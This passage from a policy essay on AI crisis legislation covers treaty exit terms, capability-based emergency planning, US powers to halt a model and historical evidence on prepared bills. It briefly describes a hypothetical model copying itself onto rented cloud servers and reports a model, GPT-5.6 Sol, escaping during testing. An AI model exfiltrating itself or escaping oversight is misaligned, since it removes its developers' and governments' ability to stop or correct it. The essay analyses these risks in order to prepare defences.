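If a country broke the rules, others would normally start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave after 90 days'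 notice. According to the draft's notes, the group could not readily find a precedent for exit terms that go this far.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the agreement's monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt that it is near will see the agreement as creating intrusive powers now to prevent something that may be far off.

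They also accept that no government is ready to sign, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as a joint declaration against AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Secure lines between American and Chinese officials would follow, similar to the crisis hotline on Green-Lowe's list of neglected policies. Bracketed notes in the full text leave the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories to later annexes.

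A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Congress would probably need to pass a separate law before officials could inspect private data centers or ban training runs. Someone who wanted this agreement ready for a crisis would have to draft that law too. The draft's notes cite the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and suggest that the government might have to compensate owners if it took their chips.

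### Planning by capability

A treaty on training runs would be little help on the day a model escaped. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026), from the British AI research group Arcadia Impact, proposes a way to work out what governments would need in an emergency without guessing which disaster will happen. It starts from the same failure as Hallett. Flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms. The government's main risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely, which excludes many of the worst AI scenarios.

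Planners first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three questions with two possible answers each. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each combination, which keeps them from writing the same story many times. When the US government made a similar list of 15 national disasters in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities that followed also emphasized terrorism.

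Next they list the capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off an AI system that is already running. Raters then judge every capability against every scenario by answering three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates, and giving two scores from 1 to 3.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and officials consider ordering the cloud companies to shut the copies down. The ratings in this table are illustrative and do not come from the pilot.

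| Test | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does this scenario create a need for it? | Yes |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without preparation? | No, since it would need legal powers and contacts at each company |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 3, if the copies have not spread |
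| Externalities | How much harm would the action itself do? | 2, since other customers could lose service |

Finally, planners apply a decision rule that reflects the government's priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in every scenario where it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and does no more than moderate harm. The shutdown order passes this rule. It also passes a "decisive-only" rule, which requires a 3 for effectiveness, and a "load-bearing" rule, which requires a capability to be both necessary and at least partly effective. It fails a "do-no-harm" rule, which requires a 1 for externalities. If officials learned of the escape only after the copies had reached other countries, the order's effectiveness might drop to 2, and it would then fail the decisive-only rule.

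Planners repeat this for every scenario and compare how often each capability passes. In the pilot, getting the right institutions to work together ranked near the top under most rules, but it was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios. Cutting off a deployed system was decisive in 32 percent, or about nine of 28. A government that wanted only broadly useful measures might therefore neglect the ability to cut off a system, even though that is the measure most likely to end a crisis.

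These results are very tentative. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and say they do not hold strongly to the rankings. All but one of the 13 appeared to need preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If larger expert panels confirm the ratings, a government that lacked just one of the necessary capabilities could still fail.

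The method is a practical way to decide which emergency laws to draft. The clauses Britain reused from its flu bill for COVID-19 helped hospitals find staff, whatever the disease. Congress could likewise start by drafting the powers that appear in many AI scenarios. But the method does not specify what should trigger their use, and it assumes a competent government acting in good faith.

### Who could order a model to stop

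For now, the quickest way to stop a dangerous model is for the company that runs it to switch it off. If the company refused, federal officials would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. The law might cover a Chinese model on American servers, but it would be hard to apply to an American company serving American customers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. It is doubtful that this power would cover a data center, or an AI accident in peacetime. A president could also act without a statute, but in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel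 mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The United States has no AI equivalent of Britain's 1984 Act, which gives a general power to respond to a type of danger.

Some bills before Congress would fill parts of this gap. The AI Kill Switch Act and the halting orders in the SAFE draft complement each other, because an order to halt works only if the developer can carry it out. The MONITOR Act relies mainly on approval before release, which would not by itself deal with a model that escapes during testing, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July.

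An official with the power to stop a dangerous model can also threaten to stop a harmless one. A president might halt a model because the company behind it had criticised him, or because his opponents relied on it during an election. Concentration of power is one of the four dangers in Mengesha and colleagues' library, and the government could be the threat in some of the scenarios for that danger.

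Requiring officials to win in court first, as Anthropic's leaked draft did, would guard against this but could take too long. A better compromise would let the order take effect at once and give the company a hearing within days. The order should also expire quickly. Britain's six-monthly reviews would be too slow, because a company could fail while it waited. The MIRI draft's 30-day limit on urgent changes is closer to the right length for a halt. That draft also requires any country that acts against an AI project to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Congress could ask the Commerce secretary to do the same.

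The trigger is the hardest part to draft. A precise one restrains officials, but it can describe the wrong emergency, as the flu plan did. California's narrow definition of a reportable incident has this weakness because it leaves out most break-ins by AI models. A federal trigger could instead apply whenever a model is running outside its developer's control, which would cover both theft and escape before anyone died. Read literally, it would also cover every open-weight model that people have legally downloaded, so Congress would have to write an exception for those models and decide when a dangerous one loses that exception.

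## How often prepared proposals become law

Anyone who studies only famous laws will find many cases of successful preparation, even if most prepared proposals fail. Historians wrote about Copeland's food and drug bill because it became the 1938 act. If Congress had dropped it, the five years of redrafting would probably be little known, and nobody would cite them as a reason to prepare legislation early. Unused drafts leave little record, particularly those that a think tank never releases.

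Adding a few failures to the list does not fully solve this, because every bill that a member introduces has text, whether it passes or dies. The three laws that the blogger gabsherm relies on may show that earlier drafts shaped what Congress enacted, but they cannot show that the drafts made a law more likely. For a fair test, researchers would need to list all the proposals on a subject before a policy window opened, record how developed each one was, and then check which passed. They seldom have such a list, so they have used simple counts, comparisons between disasters and, more recently, software that finds copied text.

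### The odds for an ordinary bill

Members of the 118th Congress (2023–2024) introduced 19,316 measures, according to Rogers (2025), writing for a bill-tracking company. The legislative data site Legis1 counts 274 laws from that Congress, or about 1.4 percent of the measures introduced. Rogers gives a rate of 3.3 percent, apparently because his 636 "passed" measures include resolutions that never become law.

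Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) called that Congress by far the least productive since at least the 1980s. With two weeks left in the term, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* counted 137 laws, exactly half the final total. The official records may have lagged a little, but much of the gap probably reflects the rush to pass bills in the lame-duck session. The present Congress had enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days, to late June 2026.

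These totals are misleading in two ways. The Conversation's *Is this the least productive Congress ever* points out that a law renaming a veterans' clinic counts the same as the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. The totals also leave out bills that fail on their own but whose text becomes law inside a larger bill, which is still a success for someone promoting the proposal. Among Senate bills that had got past committee, the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) found that 36 became law this way in the 2017–2018 Congress and 102 in the 2021–2022 Congress.

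### The odds for an AI bill

The number of AI bills has grown much faster than the number of laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a count of 88 proposed federal bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, which covers only bills that would regulate AI or study how to regulate it, lists more than 150 for the whole 118th Congress, none of which became law.

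Congress passed some AI provisions in those years, including one on airport safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that members have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, of which fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were parts of spending or defense acts, and none gave an agency broad authority over AI.

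| Bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal measures, 2023–2024 | 19,316 | 274 | 1.4% |
| Federal bills to regulate or study AI, 2023–2024 | Over 150 | 0 | 0% |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |

The state figures come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does on most subjects, so the contrast is only partly about AI. The contrast also appears in the 43 legislative documents on labelling AI-made content that *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined. Six state bills and the European Union's AI Act became law, but none of the ten federal bills did. Most of the failed proposals died because a session ended, which suggests that lawmakers ran out of time or interest before they reached a vote.

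The 119th Congress has a few weeks left, so its final rate is unknown. As of August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's selective list, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), included only one enacted law. This was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The list leaves out AI sections in larger laws, such as those in the defense act for 2026, which Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes.

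The TAKE IT DOWN Act is an example of a prepared bill that became law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December, but the House did not take it up before the Congress ended. They reintroduced it in January 2025, only two House members voted against it, and President Trump signed it in May. The second attempt took four months because most of the work was already done. The bill also had a narrow scope, a sympathetic group of victims and the first lady's support, all of which a frontier AI law would lack.

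This year's other bills have mostly stopped at a later stage than usual. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Both chambers had text to vote on and new AI incidents to cite.

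Many members introduce bills to make a point and never seek votes for them, which lowers the average passage rate, so it would be wrong to give SAFE or FRONTIER a 1 percent chance on this evidence. A bill with sponsors on the right committee has a better chance, though nobody has enough comparable cases to say how much better.

For *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected AI policies from many governments. Among the US bills, 14 of 558 had passed. They then asked language models to predict the fate of 99 bills whose outcome was settled. The score averaged accuracy on bills that passed and accuracy on bills that failed, so a model could not do well by always predicting failure. A crude rule that used only whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86. A model that read the text scored 0.80, and giving it a dated list of earlier events raised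 that to 0.89. These results hint that where a bill is introduced predicts its fate better than its text alone, though the sample is small and most of the bills had no recorded earlier events.

### The gun bills after Sandy Hook

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Few focusing events have been clearer, and supporters of gun control had been preparing for years.

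Federal law required licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer had a disqualifying record. In May 1999, a month after the Columbine school shooting, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to extend checks to private sales at gun shows, with Vice President Al Gore breaking the tie. That measure failed in negotiations with the House. In 2011, after a gunman in Tucson shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require checks for nearly all gun sales. Two days after the Sandy Hook shooting, Senator Dianne Feinstein promised to introduce a new assault weapons ban to replace one that had expired in 2004.

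President Obama endorsed both ideas in January 2013, and about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured checks on all buyers. In March the Senate Judiciary Committee approved Schumer's bill by 10 votes to 8, with no Republican votes in favour. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whom the National Rifle Association (NRA) had rated highly, then worked out a narrower version with Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican. Their version would have required checks for sales at gun shows and online but exempted private transfers between relatives and friends. It would also have made it a crime for officials to build a national gun registry, which many gun owners feared.

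The Manchin-Toomey amendment got 54 votes in the Senate on April 17, under an agreement that amendments needed 60. Harry Reid, the majority leader, supported it but voted no so that he could bring it up again later. Counting him, it was five votes short. Feinstein's ban got 40 votes the same day.

The amendment had completed nearly all the steps of readiness, with statutory text, sponsors from both parties and a bill on the floor to carry it. But wavering senators had no reason to fear voting against it. Only four Republicans supported it, and four Democrats from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota opposed it. The NRA had warned that it would count the vote in its ratings, and opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to choose a candidate on that issue alone. Public support was also weaker for the bill than for the idea behind it. When the Pew Research Center asked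 about the defeat a week later, 47 percent were disappointed or angry, but 39 percent were relieved or very happy.

The proposal was also a poor match for the shooting. The gunman had used weapons that his mother had bought legally, so a check on private sales would not have stopped him, and opponents repeated this throughout the debate. The surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act were no better a match for the September 11 attacks, but Congress passed them in 2001, when hardly any senator expected to lose a seat by voting yes.

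Supporters moved quickly where they had the votes. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, signed a strict gun law on January 15, 32 days after the shooting. In their hurry, the drafters forgot to exempt police officers from the law's limit on ammunition magazines.

Congress passed a significant gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate approved it 65 to 33. Negotiators from both parties settled for closer checks on buyers under 21, a clearer definition of who counts as a dealer, and money for mental health and state programmes. They left out the general rule for gun shows and online sales, which still lacked the votes to pass even though its text had been available for nine years.

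### Which disasters change laws

Kingdon's research partly avoids the bias of studying only successful proposals. Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy, and he wrote 23 case studies, including some of ideas that failed. He found that presidents, their appointees and prominent members of Congress mostly decided which subjects got attention. Career officials, congressional staff and academics had much more influence over the choice of solutions. The drug laws fit this pattern, since FDA staff wrote provisions that could not pass until the politics changed.

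Kingdon asked people what they were working on and why while events were under way, then asked again in later years. This method is good for learning how proposals circulate. But his study covers only two fields in one decade, and people who draft proposals for a living may overrate their importance. Kingdon also did not measure how much a finished draft raised a proposal's chance of becoming law.

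In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) used congressional testimony to compare what Congress discussed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress's response depended on more than the size of the disaster. An organised community of scientists and engineers could use each earthquake to argue for research and better building standards. Hurricanes did far more damage in most years, but there was no comparable group for them, so the hearings were mainly about relief for the victims.

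The clearest case of a prepared bill in Birkland's material is the law on oil spills. For about 14 years, the House and Senate could not agree on whether a federal liability law should override stricter state laws. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the spill helped the side that wanted to keep state powers. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place. Having a bill shortened the work, but passage still took 17 months after the spill. The same dispute over preemption now divides supporters of a federal AI law.

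In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland extended the work to aviation security and the September 11 attacks. He found that disasters often speed up ideas that specialists are already discussing. He also warned that Congress can change a policy without learning why the disaster happened.

Congress does not control when earthquakes strike, so a burst of hearings right after one is decent evidence that the earthquake caused them. The evidence about preparation is weaker because earthquakes and hurricanes differ in geography, cost and how easily officials can predict them, as well as in how well advocates organise. Any of the first three could explain part of the difference in the laws.

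*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) comes closer to an experiment. It used 25 years of gun bills to compare states that had suffered a mass shooting with states that had not. A mass shooting led to 15 percent more gun bills in that state over the following year. But in states with Republican legislatures, the resulting laws tended to loosen gun restrictions, and there was no significant rise in laws that tightened them. The shootings created an opportunity for legislation, and the party in power decided which proposals passed. Advocates of strict AI rules who are waiting for an accident may face a similar risk, since their opponents can also prepare proposals.

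### Tracing copied text

Software can now find text from earlier bills in new laws. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) compared the Affordable Care Act with other bills from the same Congress, using a method from genetics that finds similar stretches in two long sequences. They found sections that had begun in separate bills that never passed on their own. A count of enacted bills would have recorded those bills as failures.

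Wilkerson later worked with Casas and Denny on *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), which covered many more laws. They found that more Senate bills became law as "hitchhikers" inside House bills than by passing alone. So the share of bills enacted understates how often prepared text becomes law, perhaps by a wide margin.

A match shows where the words probably came from, though two matching bills may both have copied a third or used Legislative Counsel's standard phrases. It doesn't show that Congress needed the older draft, since staff might have written something similar in a few weeks without it. The studies also begin with bills that members had introduced, so they miss text that an agency or advocacy group passed privately to a committee, as CAIP says it did.

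Outside drafting is easier to study in state legislatures, because some groups publish their model bills or have had them leaked. For *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) built two datasets of bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators and companies. Legislators were more likely to use ALEC's text when they had little time or staff to write their own bills, especially if they already agreed with its pro-business views.

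Hertel-Fernandez's findings suggest that drafts are most valuable to friendly lawmakers who lack help, and that a model bill is unlikely to win over an opponent. He could not randomly assign staffing levels to states, so other differences between states may explain part of the pattern. Congress is also far better staffed than most state legislatures, but few members know AI well and the drafting office has a long queue, so on this subject parts of Congress may behave more like an understaffed state legislature.

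The largest count comes from *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), in which *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared model legislation with nearly a million bills, most of them from the states. They found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation, of which more than 2,100 became law. That is about 21 percent, which is higher than the federal rate. State legislatures pass roughly a fifth of all their bills, however, so copied bills may have done no better than average. The software could also miss model bills that legislators had rewritten.

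The reporters were more worried about the quality of the bills. One model bill they cited had "asbestos transparency" in its title but made it harder for asbestos victims to win compensation. A busy legislator could easily have assumed from the title that it helped victims.

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, worked with researchers at Brown University to study 1,804 state and federal AI bills from 2023 to April 2025, and found that they often borrow and refine one another's language. This borrowing can spread careful drafting with little extra work, but it can also spread a bad definition to dozens of legislatures before a court or an agency has tried to use it.

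### A book for a new president

Presidential inaugurations, unlike disasters, happen on known dates, so policy groups can prepare for them. During the 1980 campaign, the Heritage Foundation, then a young conservative think tank, recruited more than 200 contributors to write *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of about 1,100 pages and 2,000 recommendations arranged by government department. Heritage gave it to Ronald Reagan's transition team in November 1980, two months before he took office.

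People who favour advance preparation often repeat that Reagan adopted about 60 percent of Heritage's recommendations in his first year. Heritage calculated that figure itself and counted proposals that the administration had "implemented or initiated", so a recommendation could count before it had produced a rule or a law. In 2018 Heritage announced that President Trump had embraced 64 percent of the recommendations in a new edition, again including ideas that were still under consideration.

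Even an independent count of adopted proposals would not show whether the book caused their adoption. Heritage's authors shared Reagan's aims and wrote the book while he was campaigning on them. For instance, he had already promised large tax cuts and would have asked Congress for them without the book. A think tank can raise its adoption rate by recommending what a new president already plans to do.

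The book was still useful. A new appointee who had never run an agency could open the right chapter and find a list of offices, rules and budget lines to change. Several contributors took jobs in the administration and could carry out their own advice. Many of the recommendations needed only an order from the president or an agency head, which is far easier to adopt than a bill. The nearest equivalent in Congress would be a package for incoming committee chairs, although they cannot enact anything alone.

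### Sarbanes-Oxley and the quality of old ideas

This section has so far measured success by whether a proposal passed, but Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has argued that some prepared proposals should not have become law. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) examines the law that Congress passed after accounting frauds at two large companies, Enron and WorldCom.

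Enron collapsed in December 2001, and Congress spent the next spring on rival accounting bills that many people expected to stall. On June 25, 2002, WorldCom admitted that it had hidden $3.8 billion in expenses. With an election coming and share prices falling, few members wanted to defend the accountants. The House passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President Bush signed it 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

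Romano concentrated on four of the act's rules. Every member of a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, had to be independent of management. Auditors could no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audited. Companies could not lend money to their executives, and chief executives had to certify the accounts personally. Reformers had proposed several of these rules before Enron failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, had tried to restrict auditors' consulting in 2000 but accepted weaker limits after the industry fought the proposal.

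Romano then reviewed the research available when Congress voted. Most studies had found no link between an auditor's consulting work and worse audits. There was also no good evidence that companies did better when every member of the audit committee was independent. Executives often used company loans to buy shares in the company, which gave them a reason to want it to do well. In Romano's account, advocates of old proposals presented them as responses to the scandal, and Congress adopted them with almost no discussion of whether they worked. She wanted Congress to make the rules optional for companies and, in future, to reconsider emergency laws once the panic had passed.

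Prentice and Spence (2007) replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise Is the Received Wisdom?* that Congress had held months of hearings on Enron before WorldCom's admission, and that the research was less one-sided than Romano suggested. Their reply has merit, because a study of ordinary companies may find no average effect from consulting fees and still miss the few cases Congress was trying to prevent, in which an auditor kept quiet to protect a large contract.

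John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objected to the remedy in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that investors are too scattered to lobby well in normal times, while companies and accountants always can. In his view, strong rules can therefore pass only in a crisis, and imperfect ones are better than none. If Congress had to pass every emergency law again a few years later, the industry would have a chance to block the rules after the public had stopped paying attention.

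In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that companies' financial reports seemed to have improved and that compliance costs, which were heaviest for small companies, had fallen. But they judged the causal research to be weak and could not say whether the law had done more good than harm.

Coffee's argument applies well to AI, where a few rich companies can lobby all year and the people whom an accident would harm do not know that they are the ones at risk. The argument is a reason to use a window when one opens, but not to leave the evidence unchecked beforehand. Two years passed between the fight over auditors' consulting and the vote on Sarbanes-Oxley, so supporters had time to answer the unfavourable studies or change the proposal. The groups now drafting rules on licensing and independent audits have a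 similar amount of time, during which Illinois will start to provide evidence about how audits of AI companies work.
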